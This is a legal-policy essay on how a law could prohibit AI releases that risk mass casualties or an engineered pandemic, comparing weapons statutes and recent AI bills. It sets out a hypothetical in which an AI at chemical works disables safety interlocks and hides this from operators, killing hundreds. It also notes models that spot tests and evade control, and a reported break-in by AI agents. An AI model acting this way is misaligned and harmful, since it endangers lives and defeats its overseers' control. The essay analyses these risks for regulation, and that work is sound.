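# How a law could prohibit AI releases that risk mass casualties or an engineered pandemic

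## The two routes to mass casualties and what weapons law already forbids

A prohibition on AI releases that risk mass casualties would make it illegal to give other people access to AI systems that foreseeably help someone kill on a large scale, or that could do so by acting on their own. The gravest case considered here is an engineered pandemic, which starts from a pathogen that people have deliberately made, altered or released. Companies that train the most capable systems already test for such dangers, mostly voluntarily, and a prohibition would make part of that practice enforceable by penalty. Its drafters must decide what counts as the harm, which act the law forbids, how closely the act must be linked to the deaths, and how much the company must have known.

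The deaths could come about by two routes, and the law treats them very differently.

One route is an assisted attack. Suppose a company publishes a capable AI system for anyone to download. A man with a little laboratory training modifies it so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, and consults it whenever his work fails. After months of work that he would probably have abandoned without its help, he releases a pathogen in an airport.

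The other route is autonomous action, in which an AI system acts without meaningful human direction of the particular act. Suppose a company sets its system to cut costs across a group of chemical works. Nobody asks it to hurt anyone. It finds that the safety interlocks slow production, so it disables them and hides the change from the operators. A gas release then kills several hundred people in the next town.

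The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction, placing biological and chemical risks under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions. The routes can overlap, since a system acting on its own might hire a laboratory that doesn't know what it is making. But the difference matters legally because a human wrongdoer's choice comes between the company's actions and the deaths in the airport case, but not in the chemical works case.

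### The basic terms

A model is the trained core of an AI system. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides whether and how to release it, which means making it available to outsiders.

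Release takes two main forms. With hosted access, the developer keeps the weights on its own servers and users send requests to the model, so the developer can log and filter traffic, close accounts or withdraw the model. With open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for download. In practice nobody can recall them, and anyone who downloads the model can run it in private and train away its restraints. Developers also run models internally, whether before release or without ever releasing them, and some autonomous harms could begin there, for example at a chemical works the developer owns.

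Safeguards limit harmful use of a model. They include training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, checking accounts and restricting access. A capability evaluation tests what the model can do, for instance whether it can guide a beginner through a difficult laboratory problem. These tests give less certainty than a court might like. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. They also report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to build biological weapons. Many developers face this uncertainty on the day of release, and the weapons offences below are poorly suited to it.

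### The Biological Weapons Convention

The main international rule is the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and entered into force in March 1975. It had 190 states parties after Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*. Article I, reproduced in UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*, commits each party never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins, of whatever origin, in kinds and amounts that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". The same ban covers any weapon, equipment or delivery system designed for using these agents or toxins in war or with some other hostile aim.

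The Biological Weapons Convention has no list of banned germs. It tests the purpose for which an agent is held, so a culture that is lawful in a vaccine laboratory is unlawful in a weapons programme. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025) argue in *The INTENT Framework* that this has kept the treaty current. A pathogen designed by an AI system is still a biological agent, so the ban applies if someone holds it for hostile use.

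That argument covers the weapon but not the AI model that helped design it. A model is not a microbe or toxin, and a general-purpose model is hardly equipment "designed" for hostile use, since its developer can truthfully point to many peaceful purposes. The treaty also binds states, leaving companies and private persons to national law. Article IV requires each party to take any national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent the forbidden activities within its territory. A government could reasonably cite that duty in support of a new AI prohibition, but the article lets each state choose the means, and a state that has banned the weapons themselves will say it has complied.

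Purpose is also hard to prove. Bijl and colleagues say the treaty's critical weakness is the difficulty of proving malicious intent and the resulting lack of a verification mechanism. Negotiations on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001. States are left with consulting each other under Article V and complaining to the UN Security Council under Article VI, as the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* explains.

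Bijl and colleagues propose scoring biological facilities on technical risk, executive oversight, negligence and transparency, then sorting them into four tiers, rather than looking for intent directly. Missing precautions (no risk-benefit analysis, no emergency plan, unexplained sample quantities) would be grounds for concern whether the cause is hostility or carelessness. The idea is attractive for AI law because a developer's precautions are easier to observe than its motives, but it has two faults as a model for a criminal offence. First, they concede that it can blur unintentional failures with deliberate violations, which a prosecutor must keep separate. Second, they allow the four scores to be averaged, so good paperwork could offset a very dangerous experiment.

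### The US biological weapons offence

Congress wrote the treaty into criminal law with a 1990 act. The central provision is section 175 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* (2013). Subsection (a) makes it a crime, punishable by up to life imprisonment, to knowingly develop, produce, stockpile, transfer, acquire, retain or possess a biological agent, toxin or delivery system for use as a weapon. The same penalty applies to anyone who knowingly assists "a foreign state or any organization" to do so, or who attempts, threatens or conspires to do any of these things.

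Subsection (c) extends "for use as a weapon" to holding the material for anything other than prophylactic, protective, bona fide research or other peaceful purposes, so prosecutors do not have to prove a plan of attack. Subsection (b), which Congress added in 2001, requires no proof of a hostile aim. It sets a penalty of up to ten years in prison for knowingly possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify.

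The developer in the airport case made and transferred software. On any ordinary reading, a file of model weights is not an agent, a toxin or a delivery system, so neither subsection (b) nor the main offence in (a) applies. The assistance clause covers help to a foreign state or an organisation, but the man in the airport worked alone. A charge against the developer for helping him would have to rest on the general law of accomplices.

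If he belonged to a terrorist group, the difficulty would be the word "knowingly". The developer knew that its tests could not rule out the risk of a stranger misusing the model, but it did not know of the man, his group or their project. A conspiracy charge requires an agreement, which did not exist, and an attempt charge requires an aim that the developer did not have.

In *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) consider the most aggressive reading of section 175(a), under which publicly releasing a model useful for making biological weapons could arguably amount, in some circumstances, to knowing assistance. If a court agreed, the government could sue developers before release under section 177, which allows civil suits to stop conduct that section 175(a) prohibits, and so in effect run a licensing system. They do not expect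 this to happen, since such a suit would have no precedent. Cases under section 175(a) have typically concerned real or supposed possession, such as that of a defendant who tried to buy ricin from an undercover FBI agent. For comparison, they cite *Atchley v. AstraZeneca*, a federal appeals decision on aiding and abetting, which requires that a defendant assist knowingly and substantially, and be generally aware of its role in an illegal activity when it does so.

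The parallel chemical weapons offence, section 229, has a broader assistance clause. It covers helping or inducing "any person" in any way, so it would include helping a lone attacker. The government can also sue to stop mere preparation. But Bullock and colleagues doubt that releasing a dual-use model (one with both peaceful and hostile uses) would count as knowing assistance under this section either, and the Supreme Court has read the section narrowly. In *Bond v. United States* it refused to apply section 229 to a woman who had used chemicals to injure her husband's lover, and confined the offence to acts of war, assassination and terrorism.

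### The offence of teaching how to make a weapon

A developer might seem more exposed under section 842(p) of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, which Congress added to the explosives offences in 1999 and which covers information instead of material. The forbidden acts are teaching or demonstrating how to make or use a weapon of mass destruction, an explosive or a destructive device, and distributing "by any means" information that pertains "in whole or in part" to making or using one. A model that answers a question about producing a pathogen plausibly distributes such information on the developer's behalf, and publishing the model's weights may distribute it too.

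The mental element protects the developer, and it takes two alternative forms. Under paragraph (2)(A), the distributor must intend the information to be used for a federal crime of violence. Under (2)(B), the distributor must know that the particular recipient intends to use it for such a crime. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* treats these as two separate crimes.

A developer that sells general-purpose software does not intend a massacre, so (A) is not met. Under (B), the form of release matters. A developer that publishes weights makes them available to everyone and knows nothing of any one downloader's plans, whereas a host can see how people use its model. If an employee reads a conversation in which a user announces that he means to infect a city, and the company goes on answering him, the elements of (B) begin to look complete. It is much less clear whether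 an automatic flag that no human read would also give the company knowledge. The section can therefore apply to developers that host their models, but only after a specific warning about a specific person, which a developer that never looks at conversations may never have.

Congress set that high standard for information but lower ones for dangerous goods. Section 842 also forbids a licensed dealer to supply explosives to a buyer whom the dealer has "reason to believe" will take them into a state that forbids them. In the U.S. Code's current text on biological weapons, section 175b punishes the transfer of a listed pathogen to someone whom the sender has "reasonable cause to believe" is unregistered. Section 175c requires no hostile purpose. Anyone who knowingly makes, engineers or possesses the smallpox virus without federal authority faces at least 25 years in prison. American weapons law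 therefore already includes prohibitions that do not depend on malice, though applying one to software would be new.

### The gap, and the case for leaving it

Under existing law, a developer can therefore release a model while aware of a serious chance that it will help someone cause mass deaths, and commit no weapons offence, because it has no hostile purpose, knows of no particular attacker and has handled no forbidden material. A new prohibition would apply to the developer's own decision to release the model and would require a less culpable state of mind than purpose or knowledge. The most likely standard is recklessness, which means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.

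The gap is even wider for autonomous action. Nobody at the chemical works meant any harm, so offences that require a harmful purpose apply to no one there. International talks on autonomous weapons offer little help. The Los Angeles Times, in *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), reported in November that states meeting in Geneva had agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, without committing themselves to binding rules. The talks also concern weapons that select and attack targets without human control, which would not include a cost-cutting program in a factory.

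A treaty also looks unlikely to close the gap soon. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention* explains an old proposal to make individuals criminally liable under international law for biological and chemical weapons offences, but it concerns those who develop, transfer or use the weapons. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, wants measures under the existing treaty to cover AI-enabled risks. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dismisses calls for an international agreement on the subject as "disconnected from reality". If he is right, national legislatures will have to close the gap.

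There is a respectable case for leaving the law as it is. The attacker already commits one of the gravest crimes in U.S. law. Section 2332a of the U.S. Code, *Use of weapons of mass destruction* (2012), makes it an offence to use such a weapon without lawful authority, or to threaten, attempt or conspire to do so, which lets the police step in before anyone dies. Criminal law does not usually punish the maker of a general tool for what a stranger does with it. Congress also wrote into the 1990 Act that nothing in it was meant to restrict peaceful scientific research, and an offence based on risk alone could deter much of that research. Dangerous instructions were also available long before chatbots. A U.S. Department of Justice report on bomb-making information found that anyone interested could easily get detailed instructions, even for weapons of mass destruction, from reference books,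 the underground press and the internet.

For assisted attacks, the strength of this case depends on how much the model helps the attacker. Punishing its developer adds almost nothing to public safety if the model offers little more than a library does. But if it helps him overcome failures that would otherwise have stopped him, punishing only the attacker is a poor substitute, since someone prepared to start a pandemic may not much fear prison, and a sentence afterwards can't undo the deaths. The developer is easier to find and has far more to lose. The Department's own findings are also a reason not to dismiss the risk, since it thought attackers had probably relied on published instructions in a number of crimes, and law enforcement agencies expected more such cases.

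The argument fails when an AI acts autonomously. Section 2332a applies to "a person who" uses, threatens, attempts or conspires to use a weapon, and no person did any of those things at the chemical works.

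## Defining the harm: how many deaths, by what cause, with what exceptions

A prohibition on reckless release has to name the harm that the developer was reckless about. American legislators have mostly converged on the same wording. California enacted it in 2025, New York adopted it soon afterwards, and the main frontier AI bill in Congress follows it with a few changes. Copying it is politically attractive because disagreements over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But California's drafters chose this wording for a law that mainly requires developers to plan and report, and some of the phrases would fail in a prosecution.

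The earliest text is the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, which would have forbidden a developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then in September 2025 signed SB 53, a milder law built around "catastrophic risk". New York's legislature had by then passed the RAISE Act with its own definition of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with amendments that adopted California's wording. The two states' definitions are now identical, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*.

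In Congress, a discussion draft of June 2026 largely followed the state definitions, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. On 23 July Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, with four co-sponsors, introduced the core of that draft as H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, recommended the definition in California's SB 53 in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), and in the autumn it gave some congressional offices its own draft bill, the AEGIS Act. Illinois's SB 315 shares California's definition of a frontier model, according to the Center for Data Innovation. That definition determines only which models the bill covers, so the harm has to be defined separately.

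| Law or bill | Casualties | Damage | Listed causes | Exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, for cyberattacks and autonomous conduct only | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; cyberattack on critical infrastructure; conduct under limited human oversight that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it; other grave harms of comparable severity | Information an ordinary person can reasonably get without a covered model; harm done with other software to which the model added nothing material; harm that the developer's own acts neither caused nor materially enabled |
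| RAISE Act as passed, New York (June 2025) | Death or serious injury of 100 or more people | At least $1 billion | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; criminal conduct by a model with no meaningful human intervention | Harm by an intervening human, unless the developer's activities were a "substantial factor", the human's act was a foreseeable "probable consequence" and reasonable measures could have prevented it |
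| SB 53, California (2025), and RAISE Act as amended | Death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people in a single incident | More than $1 billion in property | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft by a model without meaningful human oversight; evading the control of developer or user | Information publicly accessible in similar form from a source other than a foundation model; lawful federal activity; harm done with other software to which the model did not materially contribute |
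| FRONTIER Act (July 2026) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53, except that the weapons clause adds cyber weapons and requires assistance "that is not publicly available" | As in SB 53 |
| AEGIS draft (autumn 2026), from press reports | Killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people | More than $1 billion | Creation or release of a biological weapon; a cyberattack; evading the developer's control | Press reports mention none |

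A drafter should copy from the statutes themselves, because summaries lose words that matter. In Counsel Stack's copy of the California code, the figure is "more than 50 people". Gluck's chart and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) both shorten this to "50+", which would include an attack with exactly fifty victims. In describing the exclusion for public information, Gluck also shortens the source requirement to "another source", omitting the words "other than a foundation model", which help determine whether one company's release can excuse a later one.

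SB 1047 would have left a court to decide whether twelve deaths, or sixty, amounted to mass casualties. It also had a catch-all for grave harms of comparable severity. Together these would have covered dangers that nobody thought of in 2024, but a developer could not have been sure which harms counted, and that uncertainty is harder to defend when the penalty is criminal. The later laws specify a number of deaths and a closed list of causes. Like SB 1047, the EU's AI Act has no casualty figure. It regulates "systemic risk", a much broader idea, and presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations pose it. The Center for Data Innovation notes that a developer may rebut this presumption.

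### The FRONTIER Act's definition, phrase by phrase

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to the stated casualties or damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of the listed things.

The bill defines neither "foreseeable" nor "material". Lawyers usually judge foreseeability by what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, whatever this developer actually thought. "Material" is harder to interpret because it could mean likely enough to matter or serious enough to matter, and a pandemic can be unlikely but very serious. Suppose the evidence puts the chance that a release leads to an engineered outbreak at one in a thousand, and the probable toll at a million deaths. The expected loss is a thousand lives,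 yet the developer could argue that a 0.1% chance is immaterial. To resolve this ambiguity, the definition of catastrophic risk should refer to "probability and magnitude", the phrase the FRONTIER Act already uses for weighing a model's benefits and risks in its separate definition of acceptable risk mitigation.

The threshold of more than 50 people seems to count deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would meet it. But the bill does not define serious injury, and a defendant would argue that a viral illness isn't an injury, even if it puts the patient in intensive care. Adding "or serious illness" would rule out that argument.

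Harm that falls short of the casualty threshold still qualifies if it includes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. This covers intangible property but not the lost value of shares. Most of a pandemic's economic cost is lost wages, medical bills and closed businesses, little of which is property damage, so whether an attack on people qualifies depends almost entirely on the casualty figure. The damage figure matters more for a disease of cattle or wheat, which SB 1047's weapons clause would not have covered because it required mass casualties.

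"Single incident" is also undefined. It could mean the attack or the exchange in which the model helped. Either way, it excludes harm that adds up across separate incidents. If a model helps twenty unconnected people make a chemical weapon and each of them kills five, a hundred people die but no single incident meets the threshold. SB 1047 did not require a single incident for weapons, and for cyberattacks it expressly counted a series.

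The listed causes are help in developing or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; a cyberattack or certain crimes committed by a model without meaningful human oversight; and a model's evasion of control. None of the lists in the table includes help with a truck bomb or a train derailment, so only SB 1047's catch-all might have covered such help.

The word "weapon" makes the clause weak against engineered pandemics. An amateur who alters a virus out of curiosity, with a model's guidance, and then lets it escape may not have made a weapon, even if the virus kills as many people as one would. "Development or release" also omits acquisition, so the clause may not cover advice on stealing a finished culture from a laboratory. A better clause would cover acquiring, making or releasing either a listed weapon or a dangerous pathogen. It wouldn't cover help with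 ordinary microbiology, because the definition would still require a material risk of more than fifty casualties.

Under the federal wording, the help must also be "assistance that is not publicly available". SB 53 instead requires expert-level assistance, which Gluck calls a relatively high standard. The federal wording better captures how a model could help a beginner, who may give up over a problem that no expert would find hard. A model that solves that problem has helped him, even if the answer was elementary. Unfortunately, the clause doesn't specify whether assistance counts as publicly available when another AI model already provides it.

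The exclusion for public information is meant to cover help that someone could get just as well from a library. It excludes any risk from information in the model's output that the public can already get, in much the same form, "from a source other than a foundation model". The law still covers a good deal of the help a model can give. The facts behind a laboratory technique may all be scattered over forty published papers, for example, but no publication explains why a particular person's culture failed. The exclusion also applies only to information, not to actions such as placing orders with suppliers or operating design software.

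SB 1047 excluded only information reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". That phrase is worth restoring, because without it a developer could rely on a paper that only a virologist could find and follow. The exclusion has two other gaps. The FRONTIER Act defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a specialised program for designing proteins probably isn't one, and anything the public can get from it might count as an ordinary public source. And once somebody pastes a chatbot's answer into an online forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model. The exclusion should not cover material that a foundation model originally produced.

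### Four cases

In the first example, the man in the airport releases an engineered virus with help he could have got only from the model. Twelve people die in the first month and 40,000 over the next two years. The definition very probably covers this, because every death arises from one release. The developer would argue that the later deaths arose from thousands of separate infections, or from governments' failure to contain the outbreak, and its argument would be stronger if the man had released the virus in six cities over a year. I expect most courts to treat an outbreak as one incident, but a statute with heavy penalties shouldn't depend on their doing so. The text should count deaths from "a series of related incidents" and attribute later deaths from a pathogen's spread to the original release. Either way, officials would not have to wait until more than 50 people had died, because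 the definition concerns the risk, which existed before anyone fell ill.

Suppose police arrest an attacker the night before his planned attack, and nobody dies. The release of the model he used could still have carried a catastrophic risk, and the arrest is good evidence that it did. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, loss of control of a model, or a model's deception of its own developer. A paying customer who asks a hosted model for help and is caught in time fits none of these, so the developer may have no duty to report an unusually informative event. SB 1047's list of incidents was better in this respect because it included unauthorised use of a model to cause or enable critical harm. A new law should also require developers to report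 any attempt to use a model to prepare a listed weapon, whether or not anyone is hurt.

In the next case, the attack goes ahead with a toxin that doesn't spread from person to person, and there are forty-five casualties: forty people die and five are seriously injured. If the attack could easily have killed hundreds, the low toll doesn't clear the developer, because the release still carried a material risk of a larger one. A careless court might judge the risk by the outcome, so the statute should state that the actual number of casualties does not determine whether the release carried that risk. But if the model could only ever have helped with attacks of about this size, the release posed no catastrophic risk, however recklessly the developer behaved. Such attacks have happened. The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and made seventeen others ill. To cover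 attacks like these, the law would need a lower casualty threshold, because redefining "risk" would not bring them within it.

The last case shows the worst fault in the text, which is that one dangerous release may exempt another. Company A has published an open-weight model that gives real help with a biological weapon, and Company B now wants to release a model that gives the same help. B can't use the exclusion for public information because A's model is a foundation model, and the drafters evidently meant that one AI release should not excuse another. But B may not need the exclusion, because the weapons clause applies only to assistance "that is not publicly available" and doesn't specify where the public might get it. Since anyone can download A's model, B's release could fall outside the definition.

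A prosecutor would reply that Congress can't have meant to block this argument under the exclusion but allow it under the weapons clause. B would reply that Congress wrote the limit into only one of the two provisions, and that courts resolve real doubt about a penal statute in the defendant's favour. B might well win. The FRONTIER Act improves one part of California's wording but weakens the weapons clause. SB 53 doesn't have this problem, because help can be at expert level no matter how many models offer it.

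The simple fix is to add "from a source other than a foundation model" to the weapons clause as well. This could be unfair to B, whose release may add very little danger when A's model is already out and nobody can recall it. But if A's release excused B, the least careful developer in the world would set the standard for everyone else. It is better to keep B's release within the definition, so that B has no automatic immunity, and let the court consider A's model when it decides how much B contributed to the risk and whether taking that risk was justified.

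With these repairs, and with Congress's figure unchanged, the weapons part of the definition would read roughly like this:

> A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that releasing a model will materially contribute to the death, serious injury or serious illness of more than 50 people, in one incident or a series of related incidents, by giving assistance in acquiring, making or releasing a listed weapon or a dangerous pathogen. Whether a risk is material depends on its probability and magnitude. Deaths from the later spread of a pathogen count as part of the incident that started the spread. Assistance does not count if an ordinary person could get it in substantially similar form from a source that is not a foundation model and does not draw on one.

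### The dispute over the fifty-death threshold

The casualty threshold became controversial after Politico reported on Anthropic's draft on 16 October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model's release or use only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. The draft leaves out automated research that could amplify the other dangers, which Anthropic's own framework included. It also leaves out the chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons that California covers.

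Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that the government could do nothing about a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people, and that the list of harms excluded others, such as AI-powered fraud. The second point is less troubling in a law about mass casualties, since a fraud rule would fit better in another law.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, made a more careful objection in a post reproduced at length in the thezvi newsletter's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. He called the bar "absurdly high", and fifty deaths was only one part of it. The risk must also be imminent, and the agency must show in detail, with no deference from the court, why nothing short of a restriction would prevent the catastrophe. The court must then weigh the restriction's harm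 to the developer, but is not told to weigh considerations on the other side. Calvin was angriest that the draft combined this bar with a clause that appeared to stop states from suspending dangerous models themselves. He thought the public would be less protected than under existing law.

Others were milder. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He conceded that a high bar might make sense to someone who feared a president would use the power against a company he disliked. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York, complained that the draft covered fewer types of risk than some existing state laws.

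*Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (thezvi) includes a reply from Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that the company had taken the threshold directly from California law, and that it neither absolved companies of liability nor restricted the government's other tools for protecting the public. He also conceded that it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds". His claim about other tools seems to conflict with the bill's reported text, under which no federal body except the Commerce Department could act to suspend a model.

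He is right about where the figures come from, but that is only a partial answer. California uses them to identify the dangers that a developer must plan for and report on. A high figure does little harm there, because a company that guards against an attack with fifty-one victims will also guard against most smaller ones. In Anthropic's draft, the same figures determine whether anybody can stop the model. The draft also adds the word "imminent", which California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include.

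Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, answered that the old thresholds had always been a compromise with industry and that events had made them outdated. In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so Mowshowitz argues that it would not have triggered anything, although any reasonable person would want it reported. The example is a weaker objection to the thresholds for reporting than to those for blocking a release. Cimino said that the draft does require a report when a model breaks containment and gets into outside systems, and the FRONTIER Act makes loss of control reportable even without casualties. The break-in does show that a serious failure of control can cause far less harm than the thresholds require. In November, when the text was still an early,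 private draft, the law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that none of the incidents leading AI companies had recently disclosed involved widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

For an engineered pandemic, the requirement that harm be "imminent" is a greater obstacle than the threshold of fifty. An attacker may need months of laboratory work after downloading a model. If the law requires the deaths themselves to be imminent, the government can't act on the day of release, the last day it could keep the weights from spreading. The FRONTIER Act avoids this by defining an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending". Under that definition, a dangerous model on public sale poses a present risk even if the first attack is a year away.

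Lowering the figure from fifty to ten would matter for anthrax, ricin and other agents that don't spread between people. It would hardly change the treatment of contagious pathogens, since a model that can help someone start an outbreak can usually help him start one with more than fifty victims. The existing federal offence of possessing a biological weapon has no minimum number of victims, and a drafter could follow it by dropping the count for biological weapons while keeping fifty for the other causes. I think that is the better choice for a law whose main concern is biological attack. The drawback is that small attacks need less skill, so it is harder to show that a model gave the attacker anything he couldn't have found in a library.

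## Choosing what to forbid: a capability, a release, a use or an outcome

Once a statute has defined catastrophic risk, its drafter must choose whether to forbid building a model with certain capabilities, releasing it to outsiders, using it in certain ways, or causing certain outcomes. That choice determines what a prosecutor must prove and whether the law can apply before anyone dies.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sorts the AI prohibitions of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions into three types. A capability prohibition targets what a system can do, however people use it. A use prohibition targets a particular application, and an outcome prohibition targets a harmful result, regardless of design or intent. The study excludes US law, where most drafts that contain a real prohibition have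 forbidden release.

| What the law forbids | What the state must prove | When it takes effect | How a developer could escape it | How it could reach too far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A capability | The model can do the listed thing | During development | Avoid the tests that would reveal the ability | Covers a locked-up research model that no outsider can misuse |
| A release | The risk was unreasonable on the day of release, or a required review had not taken place | At release, before any harm | Keep the model in-house and use it there | Withholds a useful model because of a danger that may never materialise |
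| A use | Someone put the model to a listed purpose | When the misuse begins | Supply the model and leave compliance to the users | A broad list could include vaccine research |
| An outcome | The harm happened and the developer's model caused it | After the harm | Publish the weights, so that no record links the model to the attack | Punishes a careful developer for bad luck |

Legislatures outside the United States mostly forbid uses. Schwab and colleagues found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 concern a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions are binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Only one of the 127 deals with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but the study excluded defence and national security rules, which may contain others.

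### Bans on uses and outcomes

A ban on using AI to make a biological weapon would add little in the airport case. The attacker already faces life imprisonment, and the developer, which only supplied the model, wouldn't have broken the ban.

Banning a use is more promising for the chemical plant, because the company running it can obey the ban. India's 2025 AI governance guidelines, as Schwab and colleagues describe them, call for human approval of critical actions by autonomous systems. The guidelines are advisory, but a binding version could make it an offence to let a model disable a safety interlock without an operator's consent. A prosecutor would need to prove only that the company gave the model that power. But somebody has to list the dangerous settings in advance, and a model that evades its developer's control may cause harm in a setting that nobody listed.

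Prohibiting an outcome avoids guesswork about risk, because the law applies only after people have died. The prosecutor still has to link the deaths to the model, which may be impossible if the attacker ran downloaded weights on his own computer and then destroyed it. Liability also depends too much on luck. If two developers publish equally dangerous models and an attacker uses one, only that model's developer has broken the law. For a pandemic, the penalty would come far too late, and no company could pay for the damage.

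### Bans on capabilities

A capability ban takes effect earliest, but someone must first establish what the model can do. Test results depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Existing law barely addresses these problems. None of the prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues examined sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Only two of the 136 provisions they collected on evaluating AI systems mention testing how much a model adds to what its user could already achieve. One is in the EU's Code of Practice and the other is in a UK document that binds no developer.

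The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, asks governments to agree internationally by the end of 2026 on verifiable prohibitions, most of them aimed at capabilities. According to Schwab and colleagues, evaluators independent of the developer would test models before deployment, and an international body would have the power to audit and certify compliance. The developer would have to show that its model lacks the forbidden ability. That requirement suits a danger as grave as a pandemic, but tests can't fully meet it, because failing to draw out an ability doesn't prove that the model lacks it.

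Schwab and colleagues doubt that existing national rules could supply the terms of such an agreement. The rules they collected address loss of control in four different ways, with no common threshold. Emirati ethics documents forbid systems to hurt or deceive people autonomously, New South Wales limits self-replication and calls for kill switches, India requires human approval, and the EU's Code specifies when developers should not proceed. A treaty can set terms that no national law yet contains, so negotiators might still succeed, but they would have to invent many of those terms themselves.

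US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 that they would introduce a permanent ban on developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. The bill's summary, quoted in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that can dominate humans, including by overthrowing the US government.

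A clear advantage of banning development is that a company cannot escape the ban by keeping the system to itself. But the summary's first definition is hard to apply. Software already outperforms humans at many mental tasks, so a court would need to know which tasks counted and which humans to compare it with. The definition also fits an engineered pandemic badly. A model doesn't need to outperform people to help a beginner work out why his culture died, so the man in the airport could get his help from a system well below that threshold. The ban could also stop work on a far more capable system that its developer meant to use only for designing vaccines.

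### The release bans in California and New York

A release ban allows a developer to build and study a dangerous model but not to release it until the risk is acceptable. California's SB 1047 would have forbidden a developer to make a covered model available to the public if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The same condition would have applied to the developer's own use of the model, except for training, reasonable evaluation and compliance with the law.

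The ban also covered derivatives, including unmodified copies, copies altered after training and copies combined with other software. A developer planning to publish weights would therefore have had to consider what strangers might make from them. Before training, the developer also needed a way to shut the model down fully, protection against theft and misuse, and a written protocol describing how it would test for critical harm.

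To prove a breach, California would have had to show that the risk was unreasonable, but not that anyone had died or that the developer wanted anyone to die. The bill's definitions don't cover "unreasonable", so much would have depended on expert evidence about the model and on how much a court valued the model's benefits.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Newsom (2024) never mentions the release ban. His main objection was that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which he argued could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, and that it set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large system. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting. The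 message is poor evidence that a release ban is unworkable, though CSIS notes that the bill also faced heavy opposition from industry and that its shutdown requirement was among the most controversial parts.

In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz objected to Governor Newsom's preference for looking at how people use a system, arguing that once a dangerous system exists, nobody can enforce limits on its use. This is convincing for open-weight models but less so for hosted ones, which developers can monitor. Newsom's test would also fail in the airport case, because the attacker put his questions to an ordinary general-purpose model, a setting that would not have looked high-risk.

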